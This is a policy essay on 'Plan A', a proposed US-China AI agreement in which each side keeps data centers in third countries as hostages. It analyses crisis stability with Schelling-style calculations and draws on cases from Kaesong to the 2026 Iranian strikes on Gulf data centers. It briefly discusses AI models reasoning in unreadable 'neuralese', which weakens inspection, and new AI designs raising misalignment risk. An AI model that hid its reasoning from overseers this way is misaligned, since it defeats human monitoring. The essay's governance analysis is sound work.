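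Destroying some of a determined cheat's machines would do little to stop it. If a tenfold change in compute changes the speed of an intelligence explosion fivefold, destroying half of the machines slows the explosion by a factor of only about 1.6. In 2033, an explosion that would have taken 15 days would take 24, or about 75 if 90 percent of the machines were destroyed. In 2040, destroying 99 percent would stretch an explosion from 15 hours to only about 15 days. A limited strike could still punish the cheat and show that worse might follow, but a government that wanted to halt the explosion would have to destroy or disable nearly all the machines.

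Cutting the American reserve would make China more willing to carry out the penalty. To keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute the same before and after the penalty, the United States would have to cut its reserve from 80 units to 14 if China kept 8. Washington would probably refuse, because the reserve preserves its original lead if the deal collapses. A smaller cut would help somewhat, and China might offer concessions in exchange. Inspectors would have to monitor the reserves as carefully as the exposed machines, because a secret addition to a reserve would matter far more once the exposed machines were gone.

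### Improving software before adding hardware

Forethought's preferred alternative is to avoid building so much compute. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal failed, a cheater would need years to build the machines that would already exist under Plan A.

The main drawback is that the new methods may be harder to make safe. Developers with less compute may switch from large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language to smaller ones that reason in "neuralese," internal numbers that people can't read. Inspectors would also learn less from the logs.

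Better methods could also leak to secret projects. Forethought would respond with stronger security and methods that work well only on large clusters or specialized chips. A commenter on Forethought's essay objects that software progress is less predictable than hardware progress and harder to govern, since two governments would have to argue over which research was acceptable.

Kokotajlo called the alternative "very reasonable" but preferred his own plan for several reasons. Governments can destroy a data center but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. He suspects that new kinds of AI cause more misalignment than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra compute would also let developers use safer methods that are, say, ten times less efficient, and it would bring larger economic benefits.

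Forethought and Kokotajlo both want governments to keep their options open. Forethought thinks governments could start with software and add hardware later, but would be very reluctant to destroy hardware they had started with if detection or enforcement turned out not to work. Kokotajlo puts more weight on being able to undo advances in AI itself. Forethought's case is stronger if governments wouldn't carry out MACD, because building data centers can't be reversed in practice if nobody is willing to destroy them.

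A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favors a similar plan, which he calls "Plan A*." It would restrict new compute while algorithms continued to improve, and he thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. But this restriction would remove most of the stake that Plan A relies on, so the two governments would have to put machines they already owned at risk, or rely on inspections and the ban on construction.

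## Judging whether a crisis turns the hostages into targets

Two governments can follow every rule about AI and still come close to war over something else. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the odds that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within a decade at about 48 percent. In a crisis, each side would have some of its enemy's most valuable property within easy reach. An arrangement that discourages cheating in peacetime may still lack crisis stability, meaning that at least one side would gain by moving first when conflict looks likely.

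### Data centers in the Iran war

Iran has already attacked foreign-owned data centers in a war that was not about AI. On March 1, 2026, its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another site, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). RUSI, a British defense institute, considers it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites deliberately (*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon's data centers in both countries were still offline. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also describes attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

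CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) attributes the strikes on Gulf data centers to a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) adds a military motive, since American forces had used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets. The same cloud served Gulf banks and public services.

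Like Plan A's data centers, the ones Iran struck were American machines in a third country near an enemy. But the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, and Iran had no comparable data centers to lose. The strikes show that a state at war may attack exposed machines when it has nothing similar at risk, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do if it did.

### Four moves in a crisis over Taiwan

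Suppose Plan A is in force and Chinese ships blockade Taiwan. American data centers are in Mongolia and Chinese ones are in Canada, and neither government has broken any rule about AI. Each government could seize or destroy the sites it can reach, or use them to extract concessions. It could also try to rescue what it has at its own exposed sites.

Seizing the chips would be more tempting in a crisis than in peacetime. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a war there would make working chips much harder to replace. Kokotajlo expects staff to wreck their machines before a captor arrives, but they would need warning and clear orders. Under a standing order to wreck the chips when troops approach, staff might do so in response to a military exercise near the border.

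Destroying a site would deny the enemy computing power it might be using to fight. China could therefore have a military reason to strike in Mongolia even if it had no complaint about AI. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo names a war over Taiwan as one way the deal could break down. If the deal does break down, he wants the new data centers destroyed so that the race doesn't restart with the extra compute.

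Kokotajlo hopes that destroying machines in third countries would be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp." On his view, losing the machines is tolerable if their loss doesn't start or widen the war. A strike in Mongolia seems less likely to do so than a missile strike in Northern Virginia, which could kill many Americans. But a president who had just lost $500 billion of American property might not treat even a strike in Mongolia as a way to avoid war.

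Rescuing the contents looks like the most innocent of the four moves. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reports that Amazon urged customers to move critical work out of the region after the March strikes. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* points out that cloud companies' worldwide spare capacity, though not built for defense, now works much like a military network designed to survive attack. In the Taiwan crisis, the United States could copy model weights to servers at home, transfer customers' work and perhaps truck out its best chips.

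China would see that it was losing its hostages. It might also suspect an attack, since a government planning one would first secure its own property. A three-day evacuation would give China three days to decide whether to act while it still could. An agreement can reduce this pressure by letting owners keep copies of weights and customer data at home from the start, so they have less to rescue. Because the chips are the hostages, removing them should count as a breach.

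The fourth move is to threaten the site to win something unrelated to AI. Small Wars Journal describes an Iranian spokesman's threat to strike a facility in the Gulf if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, as President Trump had threatened.

Kokotajlo's safeguard is to make destruction so expensive that nobody would threaten it over a tariff, but this works only for small demands. If China would lose $300 billion of its own machines to retaliation, it could not credibly threaten the American sites over a $20 billion trade dispute. But Chinese leaders may care about Taiwan far more than $300 billion, so a threat over Taiwan could be credible. The critic of the AI Futures Project who questioned whether Plan A is really a deal worries that an unstable president might trigger a quick and bloodless penalty for some unrelated reason. Because the penalty spares lives,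 it is less likely to start a war but easier to misuse.

### How fear can start an attack

A state that doesn't want to strike may still do so if it expects to be struck. Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

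The choice between waiting and moving first comes down to a short calculation. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, moving first is worth 0.7, and being struck first is worth 0.2. Moving first pays the same whether or not the other side was about to act. If a state puts the chance of the other moving first at *p*, then:

- waiting is worth 1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × *p*, or 1 − 0.8*p*;
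- moving first is worth 0.7.

Moving first is better when *p* is above 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5 percent. In general, the threshold is the value of restraint minus the value of moving first, divided by the value of restraint minus the value of being struck first.

| Situation | Restraint | Moving first | Being struck first | A state moves first if it puts the other's chance of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
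| Starting case | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Above 37.5% |
| The captor can use the chips | 1 | 0.85 | 0.2 | Above 19% |
| The chips are locked to their owner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Above 62.5% |
| Owners have backups and spare machines | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Above 60% |
| War looks likely | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Above 17% |
| War looks likely and the chips are locked | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Above 50% |
| War looks likely and the captor can use the chips | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.2 | At any level |
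| Moving first protects nothing | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Never |

A looming war lowers the value of restraint because neither side can count on the agreement lasting many more years. If captured chips also work for the captor, even a state that does not fear attack does better by seizing them than by waiting.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether mutual fear can turn a small risk of attack into a large one. He found that it doesn't when both sides calculate coolly and know the basic risks. Suppose each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake or on a leader's whim, and should strike first only if the other's chance of attacking exceeds 37.5 percent. Both sides then choose to wait, and each can work out that the other will, so mutual fear adds nothing to the 20 percent. But if one side's chance rises to 40 percent, the other should strike in self-defense.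 The first side can foresee that, so it should strike too, and an attack becomes certain.

Nervousness can also raise the risk of attack more gradually. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 10 percent plus half the chance it sees in the other. Both end up at 20 percent. If each instead adds four-fifths of the other's chance, both end up at 50 percent, well above the threshold.

Governments can behave like this even when nobody panics. Cabinet members may differ in how much danger they will tolerate before favoring an attack, so growing danger gradually raises the chance that a majority will support one. Schelling also argues that a government that feels more threatened will act on weaker evidence from its warning system, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm by attacking. Its rival then has more to fear and adjusts its own system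 in the same way. Both would be safer if they agreed to be less quick to react.

The evidence around an exposed data center might be trucks at the gate, a surge of outgoing data or aircraft near the border. Each could have an ordinary explanation, and all would be more common in a crisis.

### When exposure encourages restraint

Friedman objected in July 2026 that vulnerability can invite preemption, seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction on a false alarm. He argues that exposed data centers, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back, would put their owners under "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure.

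The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a state would not use the data centers to retaliate. China could destroy every American machine in Mongolia without reducing America's ability to destroy Chinese machines in Canada. If retaliation were certain and complete, moving first would protect nothing, as in the last row of the table. Even a very frightened government would then do better to wait, which is the best argument that exposure encourages restraint.

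Operating licenses make retaliation especially hard to prevent. If China destroyed the American sites, the United States could retaliate just by no longer signing licenses for the Chinese ones. China could keep its sites running only by storing up licenses in advance or defeating the locks.

There is still a use-it-or-lose-it problem, because a government that expects to lose its data centers within days might use them for a forbidden training run or a wave of cyberattacks while it can. The machines may also become part of how a state retaliates. If American forces came to rely on AI in Mongolia to find targets or defend networks, destroying it would weaken the American response, and China would gain by striking first.

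Exposing data centers therefore encourages restraint as long as each side's means of retaliation are elsewhere, captured chips are useless, and both economies would suffer about equally. Friedman's objection is stronger when armies depend on the exposed machines, when a captor could run them, or when war looks so likely that neither side expects to keep its data centers for long. Several of these conditions could change during a ten-year agreement, and growing military use of AI would make the arrangement more dangerous even if nobody cheated.

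### What the host state stands to lose

Canada and Mongolia would have their own reasons to fear a war over Taiwan. Friedman complains that Plan A treats them as convenient locations, which implies a practical problem as well as a discourtesy. He expects third countries to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology, exemptions and a share of the profits. This bargaining would take time, and each concession would give another country a say in how the arrangement worked.

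Kokotajlo thinks many countries would want to host the data centers, and if Canada refused, he would look for another host. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and might fear missing out altogether. In return for its land, it could ask to own part of the data centers and see what they were being used for. It would also gain some hard power, because it could destroy machines on its own soil. Kokotajlo considers this a huge concession to the host.

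The Gulf states' experience suggests that such power may not be worth much in a war. According to Responsible Statecraft, they had not explicitly endorsed the American campaign and had privately signaled concerns about it. Iranian strikes still knocked out banking apps across a region of 50 million people. The Emirati company G42 had agreed to phase out Huawei equipment to get American chips, and it later appeared on an Iranian list of targets. After Iran announced another attack on Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain on July 21, The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) described data center investment across the Gulf as under threat.

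Plan A's hosts would also find it hard to stay neutral. Canada is a NATO ally of the United States and might seize the Chinese sites itself if war broke out. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so every road and cable to the American sites would have to cross one of those countries. China could isolate the sites without sending troops into Mongolia. In a crisis, each rival would press the hosts for help and would have to consider that they might help the other side.

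### Remedies and their effect on enforcement

Measures that make a crisis safer often give a cheat more time. The most useful exception is locking the chips to their owner's key. In the example, the lock raises the threshold from 19 percent, if a captor could use the chips, to 62.5 percent, without delaying a missile strike or the withholding of a license. It works only if the would-be captor believes the lock will hold, so the owner might give the other side's engineers a few sample chips to try to break into.

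Keeping troops away from the sites follows advice from Schelling. He showed that a state can benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. The United States could keep its forces well away from the Chinese sites in Canada and pay for Chinese sensors on the roads leading to them.

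Distance helps against ground troops. A column driving at 30 kilometers an hour would need almost 17 hours to cover 500 kilometers, enough time to erase weights and disable chips, but paratroopers could arrive in about an hour. A buffer zone would slow enforcement only if the agreement relied on troops to wreck the machines. Forethought's proposal to keep the owner's forces away would speed up enforcement, but the other side's forces would have to stay away too.

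A compulsory delay before destruction slows enforcement the most. Waiting 72 hours would give governments time to learn whether a fire or a cut cable was an accident. Given Forethought's estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion could be, that wait would be tolerable in 2033 but far too long by 2040. The two sides could limit the problem by delaying only destruction and letting licenses be suspended immediately, provided the licenses were short enough. A government might still suspend licenses to gain leverage in a dispute over Taiwan, but it could restore them when the dispute ended.

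Hotlines are inexpensive and appear on Friedman's list of worthwhile steps. Schelling's analysis suggests they would help when neither side has enough reason to strike but each doubts that the other realizes this. A conversation may then be enough to keep both waiting. But a side that would gain by striking has no reason to be honest on the telephone. A cheat could also keep talking to buy time, so suspension should be able to go ahead during a call. The AI incident channel announced in September would probably need a link to the military one, because a Taiwan crisis would not begin as an AI incident.

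Military officers may be easier to persuade of such measures than one might expect. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005) describes safeguards against surprise attack as a way for a country to improve its own military position by working with its enemies, without having to renounce its military policy.

Separating civilian services from frontier training would address one of the main problems in the Gulf, because an attack on a training site would do less harm to hospitals and banks if they used different sites. Barring military work from the exposed sites would also remove a legitimate reason to strike them in wartime, though inspectors would have to verify compliance. Separation makes enforcement easier, because a government can punish a breach without shutting down its rival's hospitals. But it also makes the threat easier to use in unrelated disputes, and removes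 part of the deterrent that Kokotajlo relies on to prevent that.

Friedman also recommends withdrawal periods. Instead of evacuating suddenly, a state that wanted to leave could give six months' notice and keep its machines exposed until the period ended. This would work better when confidence declined gradually than during a blockade, when six months would seem very long. The notice period would not slow enforcement as long as the penalties stayed in force throughout.

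Both rivals could offer the host compensation and warning time, and promise not to bring in troops. In return, the host would promise not to hand the sites to either side. If each strike required the host's consent, enforcement would be slower and the host could demand concessions in a crisis, which is another reason to obtain consent in advance. Even a hostile state may give a warning. Iran's Revolutionary Guard told employees of 18 American companies to evacuate before a stated time, according to Firstpost. But a warning long enough to protect nearby towns would also give a cheating rival time to save its model weights.

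The rivals may not keep promises of compensation once they are at war. They could instead deposit the money abroad beforehand, perhaps $5 billion for each host, and have the holder pay for damage regardless of which side caused it. This would not slow enforcement, but it would not protect Canadians or Mongolians if the fighting spread beyond the data centers.

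## Comparing the design with earlier shared and exposed assets

States have often left valuable property within a rival's reach, though seldom to back a promise about weapons. What happened to that property when relations broke down gives some idea of how data centers in Mongolia and Canada might fare. In each case, it helps to know who gave the asset, who held it, what it was worth to each side, and what promise it backed.

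### When the host keeps the property

The Kaesong Industrial Complex opened in 2004 in North Korea, just across the border from the South. South Korean companies built and managed the factories, and North Korea supplied the land and workers. The North could seize the factories, and the South could cut off the wages, so each side held something the other valued. The complex grew from 18 firms and 6,013 North Korean workers in 2005 to 123 firms and 53,448 workers in 2012, according to the International Crisis Group. In 2016, the South's Unification Ministry put total South Korean investment at 1.019 trillion won (quoted in International Trade Compliance Update, *South Korea shuts down Gaesong Industrial Complex*, 2016). The North had received 616 billion won in cash (about $560 million), including 132 billion won in 2015.

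South Korean leaders hoped this income would give the North a reason to keep the peace, but the North never promised to give up nuclear weapons in return. It tested them in 2006, 2009 and 2013, and shelled a South Korean island in 2010. The South kept the complex open each time. CSIS's *Complexes and Generals* notes that both conservative and liberal governments were generally reluctant to let such tensions affect it. The North therefore had good reason to think the South would never close the complex as a penalty.

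North Korea closed the complex for five months in 2013 by withdrawing its workers. To reopen it, the two governments agreed that neither would suspend it again, whatever happened between them. The South broke that agreement in February 2016, after another nuclear test and a rocket launch. North Korean Economy Watch's *2016 closure of the Kaesong Industrial Complex* (2016) records that the North expelled the South Koreans and froze their companies' assets a day later. The North then put the area under military control, according to van Oosterhout.

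South Korea's own companies therefore paid much of the cost of punishing the North. Their association estimates the damage at 1.3 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Press Conference Marking 10 Years Since Complete Shutdown of Kaesong Industrial Complex*. The same newspaper's *Press Conference Marks 10 Years Since Kaesong Shutdown* reports that the government recognizes only 708.7 billion won of losses and has paid 578.7 billion, and that 30 percent of the companies no longer exist. The payments cover 82 percent of the losses the government recognizes, but only 45 percent of the losses the companies claim. An American company asked to build in Mongolia would want to settle, before construction starts, who decides the size of any loss.

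The North gained less from the factories than they had cost to build. The South cut off the electricity it had been supplying to them. By 2023, though, South Korean officials were accusing the North of running some of the factories without permission.

Russia kept much more valuable foreign property in 2022. When it invaded Ukraine that February, its airlines were leasing about 500 aircraft from foreign owners, worth around $10 billion and making up about half of Russia's passenger jets. The European Union told European owners to end their leases by March 28, and on March 14 Vladimir Putin signed a law that let the airlines register the planes in Russia and keep flying them. The owners recovered a few dozen, mostly at airports outside Russia.

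Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts, but Russian airlines bought parts through middlemen and took others from grounded planes. The sanctions made the fleet more expensive to run and less safe, but didn't ground it. The owners' one remaining hold was that Russian airlines couldn't fly the planes to countries whose courts might hand them back. From 2023, Russian insurers paid some owners to give up their claims, presumably in part to remove that risk.

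An unlocked chip would be even easier for a captor to use than an aircraft, because it needs few spare parts and never has to leave the country. The aircraft example is a good argument for locking chips to their owner's key, because withdrawing support from a captured machine reduces its value only over several years.

### Money in foreign hands

Within days of the invasion, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total and around 30 times the value of the aircraft Russia took. Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, held most of the money.

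These reserves pass three of the four tests of a hostage: Russia valued them, the holders could withhold them, and Russia couldn't quickly replace them. They still didn't prevent the invasion. Putin may have wanted Ukraine more than he wanted $300 billion, or he may not have expected to lose the money. Western governments had threatened severe sanctions without saying they would freeze the reserves, and they hadn't frozen them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze. If the Kremlin had put the chance of a freeze at 10 percent, its expected loss would have been only $30 billion.

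A clear warning might have worked better, but it would have given Russia time to move the money. Russia had already cut its dollar holdings and kept about a fifth of its reserves in gold at home. Holding property hostage can change its owner's behavior only if the owner knows about it, but an owner who knows will try to take the property back. A treaty can solve this by obliging the owner to leave the asset exposed, but Western governments had no way to demand that of Russia.

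Using a hostage once may also make other states less willing to provide one. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their usual amount, partly because they feared a similar freeze. In 2025, Belgium, which hosts the frozen money, resisted a plan to use the reserves themselves to fund a loan to Ukraine because it feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation.

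Iran had a similar experience with France. In 1974 the shah's government lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, a plant in southern France that would enrich uranium for several countries. Iran also owned 40 percent of Sofidif, a company that held 25 percent of Eurodif, according to a 1977 American document described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Iran's indirect share was therefore 10 percent, and it expected enriched uranium in return for its money.

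After the shah fell in 1979, the new government abandoned his nuclear program and stopped making payments. Eurodif and Sofidif claimed compensation, and a Paris court let them freeze about nine billion francs that France owed Iran on the loan, according to the case summary in vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. The money Iran had lent to help build a plant became security for claims against Iran.

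In 1986 France and Iran agreed that France would repay $330 million and that arbitrators would settle the rest (MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*). French officials hoped that Iran would then help with an unrelated matter, the release of French hostages in Lebanon, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* reported. The two governments reached a final settlement only at the end of 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran got back $1.6 billion including interest and kept its indirect share in Eurodif. American prices were by then about 2.8 times their 1974 level, so the money bought considerably less than the original loan would have in 1974.

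Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. By 1991 Iran wanted the fuel again, but France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. France had a reasonable legal case, since Iran had defaulted first, but Iranian officials have since cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home rather than depend on a plant in another country.

Iran had a share in the Eurodif plant in France, but that gave it no way to obtain the enriched uranium. A minority member of a joint AI project could be in the same position if all the machines were in one country. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had tried to avoid this problem by spreading atomic plants among many countries. The Eurodif loan also lasted 12 years longer than the Iranian government that made it. A ten-year AI agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and a new president might care much less about the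 machines a predecessor had exposed.

### Machines that need both partners

The International Space Station has survived two breakdowns in relations between Russia and the West. The American side supplies much of the station's electricity, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, so neither government can detach its half and keep using it as before.

Russia had more leverage than the United States after NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, because only Russian Soyuz capsules could carry crews to the International Space Station. When Washington imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of space, suggested that the United States use a trampoline to get its astronauts there. Russia still kept selling seats, and NASA eventually paid up to about $90 million for each. NASA's dependence on Russia ended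 in 2020, when SpaceX began carrying crews.

In 2022, Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling out of orbit if cooperation ended. An American astronaut came home on a Soyuz that March as planned. In July, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members. Later that month, Rogozin's successor announced that Russia would leave the project after 2024, but Russia later agreed to stay until 2028.

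The International Space Station lasted partly because neither side could gain by seizing it, and a side that broke it would have ruined its own modules and endangered its own crew. This mutual dependence protected the station, but it did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea or invading the rest of Ukraine. The partners had never made cooperation conditional on anything outside the project. A jointly run AI laboratory might survive a crisis for the same reasons, but it would then be a poor means of punishing a secret training run elsewhere.

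Dual-key missiles are technically closer to joint custody. In 1958 the United States agreed to station 60 Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England, under Royal Air Force control. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so using the weapon took both keys. Britain got ballistic missiles years before it could have built its own, and the United States got launch sites within range of Moscow. Relations between the two countries never broke down, and the missiles were out of service by the end of 1963, so nobody learned whether the arrangement would have held in a serious quarrel.

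Fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey stood above ground near Izmir, within easy range of Soviet forces, and critics said this invited attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy added a safeguard beyond the American key. On October 22, 1962, American crews in Turkey and Italy received orders to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without his permission.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months. The United States did not tell the Turkish government about this promise, and the last missiles left in April 1963. Turkey held a key that let it veto a launch, but it had no say in whether the missiles were traded away. A country that hosted the data centers, such as Mongolia, would run the same risk. In a crisis, the United States and China could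 agree to close the data centers in exchange for something else, and the host would lose the income and influence it expected from them.

Allies shared both sets of missiles. The British and American officers wanted to deter the same country, and either government could have asked the other for help if a key had gone missing. But rival states sharing custody of AI compute and models would each hope to find a way around the other's key.

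### Data centers under fire in the Gulf

Iran attacked American-owned data centers in the Gulf more than once in 2026, although several of the reports conflict. The March strikes on Amazon's sites are the best documented. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon described damage to the buildings and the power supply, and further damage from the water used to put out fires.

Later claims need more care. NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier* relays a Financial Times report that another drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1. The next day Iran said it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government denied it (China Daily, 2026). In July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, Iran's state media said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain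 in retaliation for American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and Amazon's public dashboard showed no change that day, as International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) reported. But CNN counted it as a second missile attack on the site and cited satellite images of extensive damage there, though some of the damage may date from the spring.

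Iran's data centers were attacked too. NDTV reports that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11. An American-Israeli strike in early April hit the Sharif University data center that supports Iran's national AI platform, according to The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*. So Iran had some data centers to lose, though nothing on the scale of Amazon's. But a bank's computers were a very small stake in a war that had begun with the killing of Iran's supreme leader, and losing them in March evidently didn't stop Iran from continuing to threaten and attack American data centers.

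Iran probably knew little about the data centers it hit. The Iranian news agency Fars said the aim in Bahrain was to "identify the role" of such centers in supporting the enemy's military (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites in the Emirates were doing military work. A rival may therefore attack an exposed data center on suspicion alone. Regular inspections under an AI agreement could reduce that suspicion, at least until a crisis interrupted them.

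The strikes did lasting damage. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three groups of data centers in the Emirates (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An attacker may not need to hit the chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. This evidence supports the assumption that a state can make a rival's data center useless for months with modest weapons.

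But the owner, Amazon, suffered less than the damage suggests. Most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copies, according to Haranas, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on new infrastructure and other investments in 2026. Customers in the Gulf bore the heaviest losses. Amazon's shareholders also had no say in whether the United States bombed Iran.

Iran explicitly tried to use one site as a hostage. In April, the Revolutionary Guard threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure (The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). By July, a ceasefire was already breaking down, according to PBS's *U.S. and Iran exchange intensifying fire across the Mideast* (2026). The threat may have contributed to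 American restraint in between, or may have made no difference. Most of the campus had not been built yet, so Iran was threatening an investment more than a working facility.

To make its data centers harder to hit after the attacks, the UAE will probably build a network of sites instead of one 26-square-kilometer campus, with air defenses and some facilities underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

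Any host would want to protect the data centers on its territory, but Plan A needs them to stay vulnerable. If Mongolia put American data centers inside a mountain, or bought interceptors to protect the towns around them, China's threat would weaken even if nobody intended to cheat. The agreement would therefore have to limit how well a host could defend its own territory. Governments that saw what happened in the Gulf in 2026 may find that limit harder to accept than the risk of a strike.

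### Royal relatives and European wars

A handful of cases cannot show how often exposure prevents a fight, but European royal families provide a much larger sample because their members lived in foreign courts for centuries. In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) assembled data on royal kinship, monarchies and wars from 1495 to 1918. Their online appendix describes how they rebuilt an existing genealogy as a network that changed with births, marriages and deaths, and added sources on when each country left a war.

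Comparing related and unrelated monarchs would reveal little about whether family ties kept the peace, because kings already on good terms were more likely to marry their children to each other. Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened when a relative of both rulers died for reasons unrelated to politics, which weakened the tie between the two courts at a time neither had chosen.

Suppose, for illustration, that related monarchs are at war with each other in 2 percent of years and unrelated monarchs in 4 percent. If the risk for a related pair rises from 2 to 3 percent after a shared aunt dies of a fever, but stays the same for similar pairs whose aunts survive, the tie itself accounts for about half of the difference between related and unrelated monarchs. The rest presumably reflects whatever led the families to marry.

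Benzell and Cooke found that these deaths led to substantially more frequent and longer wars, and their evidence suggests the deaths mattered only because they changed the kinship network. The share of European monarchs with kinship ties tripled over the period, which they think helps explain why wars became less frequent. This is better evidence than the individual cases because it compares many pairs of states and includes years when nothing happened.

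The study is still only indirect evidence about hostages. According to the American Economic Association's summary, princesses in foreign courts could serve as "hostages, representatives, or spies," and family ties were also channels of communication. If wars followed an aunt's death because two kings had lost someone who carried messages between them, a hotline would be a closer modern equivalent than a shared data center, which would not pass messages between governments or urge them to keep the peace.

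The study also measures the loss of existing ties, so it doesn't show what would happen if two hostile courts arranged a marriage purely as security. Ties that reduce the average risk of war can still fail in the worst case. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though their monarchs, George V and Wilhelm II, were first cousins.

### Why failures are easier to find

Newspapers can report that Russia has kept $10 billion of aircraft, but not that a government considered breaking a promise and decided it had too much to lose. Officials may not admit to such a decision even in their memoirs, since they would be admitting that they had considered cheating.

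Exposed assets can seem to fail much more often than they do if historians learn of a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Suppose that such assets face 40 serious tests, and that they deter a breach in 30 and are seized or destroyed in the other ten. If historians learn of 95 percent of the failures but only 5 percent of the deterred breaches, they will know of about 9.5 failures and 1.5 successes. The assets will seem to have failed 86 percent of the time, when the true figure is 25 percent.

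A different bias makes exposure look safer than it is. Companies and governments mostly put property in countries where they expect to keep it, so many past arrangements, such as the one for Britain's Thor missiles, were between friendly states and were never tested. The cases most like an agreement between the United States and China, such as Kaesong, are rare because rivals seldom agree to expose anything valuable.

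Hardly any of the owners in these cases intended their assets as hostages. The leasing companies wanted rent, Russia's central bank wanted safe savings, and Amazon wanted customers. Nobody had written down which act would make the owner forfeit its property, who would decide whether that act had occurred, or how the owner could get the property back. These cases are therefore much better evidence of what happens to exposed property once a conflict has started than of whether a deliberate exchange of hostages, with agreed triggers, would have prevented the conflict.

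Even so, the cases give some guidance about design. In the aircraft case, one side could use the property by itself, and it kept it. The space station's partners had to cooperate to get any use out of it, and they went on cooperating through a war. The two-key chips proposed for AI would fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how well the locks worked.

| Asset | Giver and holder | Worth to each | Promise it backed | When relations broke down |
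|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesong factories | South Korean firms gave; North Korea held | South: 1.019 trillion won invested. North: 132 billion won in cash in 2015 | To keep the complex open; only a hope of peace | North closed it in 2013; South closed it in 2016, and North froze the assets |
| Leased aircraft | Foreign lessors gave; Russian airlines held | Owners: about $10 billion. Russia: half its passenger jets | To pay rent and return the planes | Russia kept most of them and went on flying them |
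| Central bank reserves | Russia gave; Western states held | Russia: about $300 billion. Holders: leverage, and later income for Ukraine | None stated in advance | Holders froze them after the 2022 invasion |
| Eurodif loan and share | Iran gave; France held | Iran: $1 billion and expected fuel. France: money for the plant | To supply enriched uranium to Iran, which would pay for it | Iran defaulted, France withheld repayment, and they settled in 1991 |
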